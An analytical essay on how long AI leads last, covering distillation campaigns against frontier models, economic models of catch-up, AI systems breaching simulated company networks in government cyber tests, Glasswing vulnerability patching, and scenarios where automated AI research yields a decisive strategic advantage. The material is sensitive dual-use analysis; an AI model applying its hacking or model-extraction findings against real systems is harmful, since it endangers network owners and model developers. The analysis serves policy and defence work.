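The accusations grew in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), an advisory from three American security agencies, named six companies and described distillation as the core of their strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in a campaign against its reasoning models but offered no hard evidence of the connection, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said developers everywhere, including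 American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

Whether distillation is the main source of the followers' progress matters more here than whether it breaks the rules. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distillation mostly gives a model a good start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever worked. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason this way without examples from another model, though less efficiently. Neither Beren nor Anthropic is neutral on this question. Beren works at Zyphra, a developer that also distils, and Anthropic says its findings support the export controls it has long favoured.

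The dates weaken the agencies' case. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. They also say Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became publicly available only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. Distillation has clearly helped the followers, but the evidence that they would stall without it is weak.

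The leaders have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in requests, checks some kinds of account more carefully, and shares what it learns with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The security agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. But when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than questioning the model directly (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

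A leader could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling it. If distillation did stop, Beren expects Chinese developers to pay experts to write out solutions, as American developers already do. That would be slower and more expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be only temporary and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

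### Why copied answers fail on long tasks

A model that has learned only from an expert's worked solutions may not know what to do after making a mistake, because few of those solutions show how to recover from one.

Suppose a copied model gets 1% of steps wrong in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average, it gets about half a step wrong on a task of ten steps and about 37 wrong on a task of 100 steps, so a task ten times as long produces about 70 times as many errors. A model that could always recover would average one error per 100 steps. With a small error rate ε and H steps, the expected number of errors is roughly εH²/2 without recovery and εH with it.

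*From Correction to Mastery* (2025) describes a way round this. The student model attempts a task, the teacher finds and corrects its earliest mistake, and the student carries on from there. Training on these corrected attempts makes errors grow in proportion to H instead of H². A follower could use the leader's model as the teacher, but it would have to submit its own attempts one by one. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did something similar on a small scale when it had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DeepSeek did too little of this for it to have had much effect, and that nobody could afford to use the strongest models this way throughout training.

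Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can give a follower a start on long tasks, but the follower has to finish the training with its own engineers and chips. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, including the failed ones, so another model's answers can't replace them. According to Beren, the hard part is building varied tasks with reliable scoring that a model can't cheat. Generating the attempts also takes most of the compute.

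### Compute or secret techniques?

If a leader's advantage came mainly from secret techniques, leaks would do more to end it than chips would. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Then they fitted the equation

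ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, and β came out at 0.79. "Period" measures progress that all developers shared, and "developer" measures how much better one company's models did than their compute and release date would predict. Mertens and colleagues call this the company's secret sauce. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The rest varied from model to model, even within one company.

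To see what drove progress, they compared the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that could do so. The table splits each change in log-odds into its sources:

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
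| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold and accounted for more than all of the improvement, while shared progress was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Among small models, compute fell by a factor of 50, and better techniques made up the difference. About half of that contribution came from shared progress and half from techniques specific to a company. Small models may also be easier to improve because developers have enough compute to repeat experiments on them.

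The comparison overstates the role of technique in small models for two reasons. First, picking the smallest model that reaches a given score tends to select an unusually efficient one. Second, Mertens and colleagues count a good teacher model as part of the "secret sauce", but their compute figure covers only the student, so a distilled model appears to have needed less compute than it did.

The results are less informative about the secrets of the leading companies. The estimate for OpenAI implies that its techniques were worth about ten times as much compute as those of small developers, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 550. The study also left out reasoning models, and it can't detect secrets that a company needs to be able to use 5,000 times as much compute.

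Taken at face value, the equation implies that if the leader scores 80%, an equally skilled follower with a tenth of the compute scores 64.5%. If distillation were worth a fourfold increase in compute, the follower would score 74.5%. If the leader stopped improving, shared progress alone would make up for the tenfold shortage of compute in nearly two years.

### Will extra compute stop mattering?

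*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues instead that poor developers will nearly catch up with rich ones in the long run, because each increase in compute brings less improvement than the one before. Thompson is an author of both papers.

They measure improvement by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token of human text more accurately. They assume that

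L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is compute and 1.7 is the lowest loss any model can reach. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the distance that remains. One developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader starts with $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. Better chips and algorithms also make every dollar 3.9 times as effective each year, for both of them. After t years, the gap in loss is about

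0.85 × (e^(−0.21t) − e^(−0.41t))

The gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09.

The poor developer catches up this way only if both developers keep training their models to do the same thing. A limited number of abilities help to predict human text, and the poor developer's model eventually learns most of them. With reinforcement learning, the leader can choose new tasks and train its model in skills that hardly appear in human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model of catch-up applies in that case. They also point out that in competitive games, a player with ever more compute might keep pulling away, at least until both players are close to perfect play.

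A small gap on single questions can also be a large gap on long tasks. By the secret-sauce equation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute scores 97.8% when the leader scores 99%, so the two seem to have converged. But at those rates, on a task with 100 steps that must all be right, the leader succeeds 37% of the time and the follower 11%.

Better algorithms probably don't benefit everyone equally either, since about half of the technical progress in cheap models seems to have been specific to individual companies. Gundlach and colleagues give mixed data. The best model costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens came much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, but when they compared models by size, the gap was steady or growing. Cheap models will probably keep catching up on the tasks that today's best models do well, but the leader may have moved on to other tasks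 by then.

### Leak or independent discovery?

Even when a rival produces the same result, it can be very hard to tell whether it copied anything. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

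The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about their unpublished work (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

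Both accounts could be largely true. When thousands of agents can test a method within days, a leak can be damaging even if it reveals only that the method looks promising. But agents that fast could also have tried many methods and found the right one without a leak.

The timing doesn't establish whether there was a leak either. Suppose two groups would produce such similar results within a few months 80% of the time with a leak and 40% of the time without one, because both had recently gained access to equally capable AI. Someone who first thought a leak was as likely as not should then put the chance at only two in three. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which shows that they were doing serious work of their own, although OpenAI's proof had been public for ten weeks by then.

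Whether there was a leak matters more for deciding who gets credit than for judging how long a lead lasts. If there was one, a rumour was enough to end the lead, and if there wasn't, even perfect secrecy would not have preserved the lead.

### When the data and laboratories are private

A published proof can include everything needed to check it, but a leader whose advantage comes from physical experiments can keep much more to itself. Suppose it tests 1,000 new materials, finds that 50 work, and sells only those. Rivals can buy and analyse the 50 that work, but they learn nothing about the 950 that failed. They can copy the existing products quite cheaply, but the leader still has 20 times as many results for training a model to predict what to try next.

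If the leader sells access to that model, rivals can distil it by training their own model on its predictions for, say, a million materials. The copy might do well on materials similar to the ones the leader tested, but it would also inherit the original's mistakes, and the rivals couldn't check the predictions against the leader's measurements. The copy would also soon be out of date as the leader added results. Taboga thinks private data helps protect established AI companies, but that its value will depend on how well and how cheaply rivals can distil.

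A follower could not get the laboratory itself from answers, however many it collected. Dotterrer makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a bomb, largely because the materials are hard to get. He thinks AI is easier to copy because chips are on sale all over the world. An AI developer that relied on specialised instruments would be harder to copy, because a rival might need years to build them.

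The company with the best AI may not have the best data or laboratories. According to Interconnected, Xiaomi's data from its devices and ByteDance's video data are at least as good as Apple's or Google's. A follower in language models could therefore start ahead in a field where progress depends on measurements that only it has made.

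## How long does a defender's head start last?

A developer that is ahead in AI can share its lead by giving defenders its best system before attackers have anything comparable. The defenders can then look for weaknesses in their own software and repair them. This protects them against a particular weakness only if

L + A > F + R + I

L is the follower's lag, the time attackers take to get an equally capable system, and A is the time they then need to find the weakness and attack. F is the time the defender needs to find the weakness, R is the time to make a fix, and I is the time to get it installed. AI can make F very short, but R and I depend largely on people, who have to check the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade everyone who uses the software to install it.

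Computer security in 2026 is a good place to test the condition, because researchers have measured or estimated most of these times.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

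Anthropic did not have this ability to itself for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also dates to April, reached a similar level (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). A newer version of Mythos Preview then did better on The Last Ones and broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to breach (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

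AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building one with the security firm SpecterOps. In its earlier networks, AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find. The new network, Zero Energy, had no planted path and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it.

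| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | all 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

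Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. Hacking is a kind of empirical search, but the tests are so fast that A can be less than a day.

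A real company would be a harder target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that the model's safeguards were off, and that a set-up error gave it an advantage at the start. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its successors succeeded in every run they finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". A network that is safe from one generation of models can apparently be breached reliably by the next, so defenders have to find and repair weaknesses again for each generation.

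### How soon attackers get the same tools

Most attackers can't use the best closed models freely, because developers watch for misuse and can ban accounts. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and users can often remove its safeguards. The time by which open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking is therefore a reasonable first estimate of L.

Epoch AI estimated the length of this head start on 16 October 2026 using its Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability in early 2026.

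AISI had estimated a slightly shorter lag in the summer, using a different method. It tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks, then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two estimates overlap, so it's unclear whether the lag is shrinking.

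Lyptus Research, in a third estimate, puts open-weight models 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. It also found that the length of hacking task the best models can manage, measured by how long a person would take, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder). This means attackers with open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as defenders with the best closed models can.

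If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by the lag Epoch AI estimates, they would match the Mythos Preview of 7 April in October or November 2026. They would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, by about May or June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation. The open-weight models it tested had matched closed models from before April, and it could not tell whether they would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

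L also varies between defenders. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before Glasswing began. Defenders outside the programme lost nine weeks of the head start waiting for Claude Fable 5. An attacker who gets round a closed model's safeguards, or buys access from an illegal reseller, may have no lag.

### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

Glasswing found flaws quickly. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those.

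Maintainers had fixed few of these flaws by November. That month VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, went through Anthropic's public ledger of the findings. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 of those fixes had appeared since 8 September.

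Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) found that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's count seems the better measure of repairs. Its 12% is still low, but the ledger had more than doubled in length since early September, so many maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond.

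Anthropic blames the shortage of people to check findings, and says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not had the capacity to report. By November, about 31,600 of the possible flaws still had no outside review. Reviewing them all would take nearly three years at the average pace since April. Defenders can therefore lose their head start even if each repair is quick, because the repairs have to wait in a queue.

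If findings are sent without the check, maintainers have to do it themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. The 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so his result doesn't contradict it. But false reports still take up time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

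The ledger also leaves out what was probably the most successful part of Glasswing, in which partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix flaws in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic. In May, Anthropic described a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Nobody outside these companies knows how many flaws remain, but a company with paid engineers working on its own code would plausibly fix them faster than a volunteer with a backlog of reports.

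VulnCheck suspects that the delay has already let others find the same flaws. It cites the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates, but it seems to have misread that figure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The worry is still reasonable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers with those models were never behind at finding flaws, and Glasswing's partners had much less of a head start than they thought.

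### From a repair to a protected computer

A published fix protects users only once they install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median delay between disclosure and patching of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to use, and 107 days for others. Attackers are much faster, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 that Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Epoch AI has also found that published fixes can help attackers reach users who have not yet received them.

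As a rough test of the condition, suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day it gets a new model. People who find new flaws usually keep them private for about 90 days so that maintainers can fix them (Help Net Security's *Anthropic*). If the maintainers use all 90 days and the typical user needs another 107, the process takes 197 days, or about six and a half months. That is the middle of Epoch AI's estimate of the attackers' lag. The typical user would be protected just as attackers caught up, and half of users would still be exposed.

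If users install a repair at a steady rate, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is

2^(−(L − F − R)/m)

where m is the median time to install. With F + R at 90 days and m at 107, the share is 81% for a lag of four months, 50% for six and a half months and 25% for ten months. Faster installation would help much more than a longer lag. If the median fell to two weeks, a lag of six and a half months would leave fewer than 1% exposed. The real figure would be higher, because some people never update old equipment.

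The Moody's data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and organisations may have sped up since. Anthropic plans to cut the private period to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027. That would save two months if maintainers can keep up, but if they can't, attackers will learn about flaws that nobody has repaired.

### Using the delay to prepare

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". On this view, society should accept that the capability will spread and use the delay to prepare. The argument is that trying to keep it from others permanently is a losing strategy, because it gets cheaper to reproduce every year. AISI reasons similarly when it describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

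Using a lead to give defenders a head start is far more modest than using it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but even a few months are worth having if people use them well. That is a clear reason to slow the spread of a dangerous capability even when nobody can prevent it.

A defender's head start may be too short. By the calculation above, a four-month lag leaves most users exposed. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Most organisations take longer than that to replace an old computer system.

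Defenders may also find it harder to use the same AI. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the machines that hold its patients' records.

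So far the evidence is mixed. By September, software makers had spent months issuing patches at record rates, and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal access to closed ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. If so, the victims had not dealt with familiar weaknesses, and a longer head start for the people who find flaws would have done little for them.

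### Biological defence

A remedy for a disease takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. A lag of six and a half months would have ended almost five months before Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine got through its trials and review. A factory also has to make every dose and someone has to inject it, whereas anyone can copy a patch for free.

Defenders against a biological attack can't find and fix every flaw in advance. A software company can find and fix bugs in its own code before anyone attacks, but nobody can repair the human immune system that way. A vaccine developer usually has to know roughly which pathogen to expect, and an attacker would have good reason to choose a different one.

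A is much larger in biology. Someone who gets a plan for a dangerous virus from an AI system still has to obtain materials, grow the virus and find out whether it works, and much of that takes tacit knowledge. These delays could give defenders years, but very little time if a competent group had already done most of the laboratory work. Nobody has measured the lag itself for biology, and AISI warns that its hacking results can't be extended to other abilities.

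The best use of a buffer here is probably to prepare defences that work against many pathogens, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Governments can put these in place without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. They can also build vaccine factories and agree on trial procedures early, which would shorten R and I when a new disease appears.

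### Does a defender have to be ahead everywhere?

A defender doesn't need to repair every flaw, because attackers use very few of them. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws, and Microsoft, where Tsarfaty and Begam work, advises defenders to start with those. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. A 12% repair rate might therefore be good enough if it included the flaws that attackers use.

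But which flaws attackers use depends on what an attack costs. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small firm, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A human expert who needs 20 hours at $100 an hour costs $2,000, so the firm is not worth attacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price the attack is profitable. Moody's analysts expect smaller companies to become worthwhile targets for this reason. As attacks get cheaper, more places need defending, so a list based on past attacks will tend to be too short.

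Against criminals, a defender has to be ahead mainly where an attack costs little compared with the reward. A defence meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe has to cover every route to it, including the expensive ones, because a government or a fanatical group might spend almost anything for one success. It can still ignore the thousands of flaws that aren't part of any such route.

Some protections work even if the defender doesn't stay ahead. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Defenders have to patch each new flaw before attackers exploit it, but a water company has to disconnect its pump controls from all outside networks only once. After that, even an attacker with a much better AI would still need to get someone into the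 building.

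## Can a lead grow once AI does the research?

In the historical cases of copying and catching up, people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over that work, a leader might use its best system to build a better one sooner, then use that one to build the next, and its lead could grow by itself.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Anthropic's AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI matched expert researchers without costing more to run, one leading developer's present chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Chan and colleagues think a state might use an explosion in AI progress to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. That would depend mostly on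 whether followers sped up too, and on how much of the research still had to wait for experiments.

### The same lag at a faster pace

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known argument that a short lead could be enough, in a 2019 essay that AI Impacts republished. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

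Recent measurements show how the value of a lag depends on the pace. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The leader's advantage in task length is

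2^(lag / doubling time)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag therefore puts the follower behind by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be only about 1.5. If the leader's model could manage 24-hour tasks, the follower's could manage 11-hour tasks at the faster pace and 16-hour tasks at the slower one.

Neither difference looks decisive. Even at the faster pace, the leader would have to be two years ahead for its model to manage tasks a hundred times as long as the follower's model can. METR's tasks also largely involve software, so they don't show that laboratory work is speeding up.

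In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrects a serious mistake in his earlier argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind. The wind represents AI research that everyone can use.

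Suppose a field makes ten useful discoveries a year and the leader has kept thirty to itself, which gives it a three-year lead. If AI speeds the field up to a hundred discoveries a year, the same thirty amount to a lead of less than four months. If dominance takes 300 private discoveries, which would have been a thirty-year lead at the old pace, the leader is as far from it as before, because faster progress has shortened the lead it has and the lead it needs by the same factor.

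The leader pulls further ahead only if it adds to its private discoveries faster than its rivals add to theirs. Kokotajlo still thinks that could happen. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up less than research does, which is what produces a lead of many advances in the earlier model of tests and leaks. But some leaks have become very fast. MiniMax took less than a day to start distilling a new version of Claude.

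### When the follower speeds up too

Gan's model can show what happens to a lead when AI speeds up one side or both. As before, a is the follower's own speed and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The formula for catch-up time follows from how the gap G shrinks once the leader stops:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

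This reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, which is how much the follower was gaining from diffusion, divided by how much it was gaining from its own research, when the leader stopped. The catch-up time is then

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

A follower that had been keeping pace was gaining a + δG₀ points a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months, or u/[δ(1 + u)]. With u = 3.9 and δ = 0.132, the lag is six months, the catch-up time is 12 months, and the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader.

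The six and the twelve come from a scenario, so the 80% is not a measurement, and it is sensitive to both inputs. With the same catch-up time, the share of the follower's progress that came from the leader would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

If the leader keeps going at a steady v points a month, the gap settles where the follower's total speed matches the leader's:

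G = (v − a)/δ

The table applies this to the example used earlier, in which the leader gains two points a month and the follower's own research brings 0.4:

| What AI speeds up | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| Both sides' research doubles | 24 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| Both sides' research and diffusion double | 12 points | 3 months | 6 months |
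| Only the leader's research doubles | 27 points | 6.8 months | 17 months |

If research doubles in speed on both sides but diffusion does not speed up, the gap doubles and the lag stays the same, as with the two cars. If diffusion also doubles in speed, the gap stays the same and the lag halves. So the most useful thing to know about automated research may be how much it helps a follower understand and reproduce the leader's work. AI that can do original research should also be good at working out how someone else's system works, which is a reason to expect faster diffusion.

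In Gan's full model, AI makes research ten times as productive over the period, and the follower benefits from its own AI. In a race at full speed, the follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9. Halving diffusion would raise the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would raise it to 13.5. Secrecy helps this leader a lot because the follower depends heavily on diffusion.

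Growing supplies of computing power help latecomers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a similar model in which a laboratory normally spends half its compute on making its AI more capable. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same research path by spending only an eighth of its compute, because it has four times as many chips at each stage. If it still spent half, it would start out twice as fast as the leader did. But this assumes that the latecomer has as much compute as the leader on any given date, and many followers have less.

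### When the gap feeds on itself

Gan's gap eventually stops growing if the pace is steady. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a gap between two economies would keep widening.

Sytsma tracks a technology gap, x, which is how much better the leader's AI is, and a deployment gap, z, which is how much more AI labour the leader has at work in its economy. Both are logarithms of ratios, so when a gap doubles, a twofold advantage becomes a fourfold one. Once the initial head start has faded, and if there are enough chips, the gaps change each year by

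technology: βz − mx

deployment: ρx − nz

Here β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. The rates at which the gaps would shrink on their own are m and n, and a rate of 0.14 would halve a gap in about five years. If m and n are both positive, the gaps widen when

βρ > mn

In one of Sytsma's examples, a "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, while m and n are both 0.2. The gaps widen because βρ (0.81) is greater than mn (0.04), and at first they double about once a year. In another example, a "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and m and n are both 0.25. Here βρ (0.005) is less than mn (0.0625), so the gaps close, eventually halving about every four years.

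A shortage of chips can change the result, because the leader then can't deploy more AI without buying more hardware. The gap widens in that case if

βμ > m(k − μ)

where μ measures how strongly a higher income adds to the hardware lead, and k is the rate at which that lead would shrink on its own. In a third example, which Sytsma calls a "stable gap", the gaps would widen if chips were plentiful (0.08 against 0.0225). With a shortage they slowly close, because βμ is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.015. The flywheel still widens the gaps during a shortage, but they take four or five years to double instead of one.

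Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years:

| Main cause of the hundredfold gap | Simulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap that widens by itself | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Learning from deployment | 2 | under 1% |

These shares depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed. A technology gap that widens by itself corresponds to a negative m, and Sytsma drew m evenly from between −0.5 and 0.3. About 2,500 of the simulations therefore had a negative m by assumption. Roughly 78% of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The results are good evidence that self-widening technology gaps would be dangerous in such an economy, but not that such gaps are likely.

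Sytsma reached the −0.5 by assuming that only the leader automates its research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Nobody has measured that share, and it would probably be smaller if a follower automated its own research six months later.

The length of the initial head start mattered less. When investment adjusted quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of the simulations, and a two-year head start did so in 62%. Sytsma also tested restrictions that begin once the leader is five times as rich as its rival. Waiting that long to respond usually failed where the technology gap widened by itself. Even the strongest package prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the cases where this happened, compared with 93% of the others.

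Self-improving AI does not necessarily produce a negative m. If two developers both improve by 10% a month, the ratio between them stays constant. For the gap to widen by itself, the developer with better AI must improve by a larger percentage each month than the other. That requires progress to accelerate, which a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent.

### Can more researchers replace more chips?

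Chan and colleagues describe the balance between the growing AI workforce and the growing difficulty of new discoveries with a number, r. With AI doing all the research, progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and fade if it were below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided nothing else held it back.

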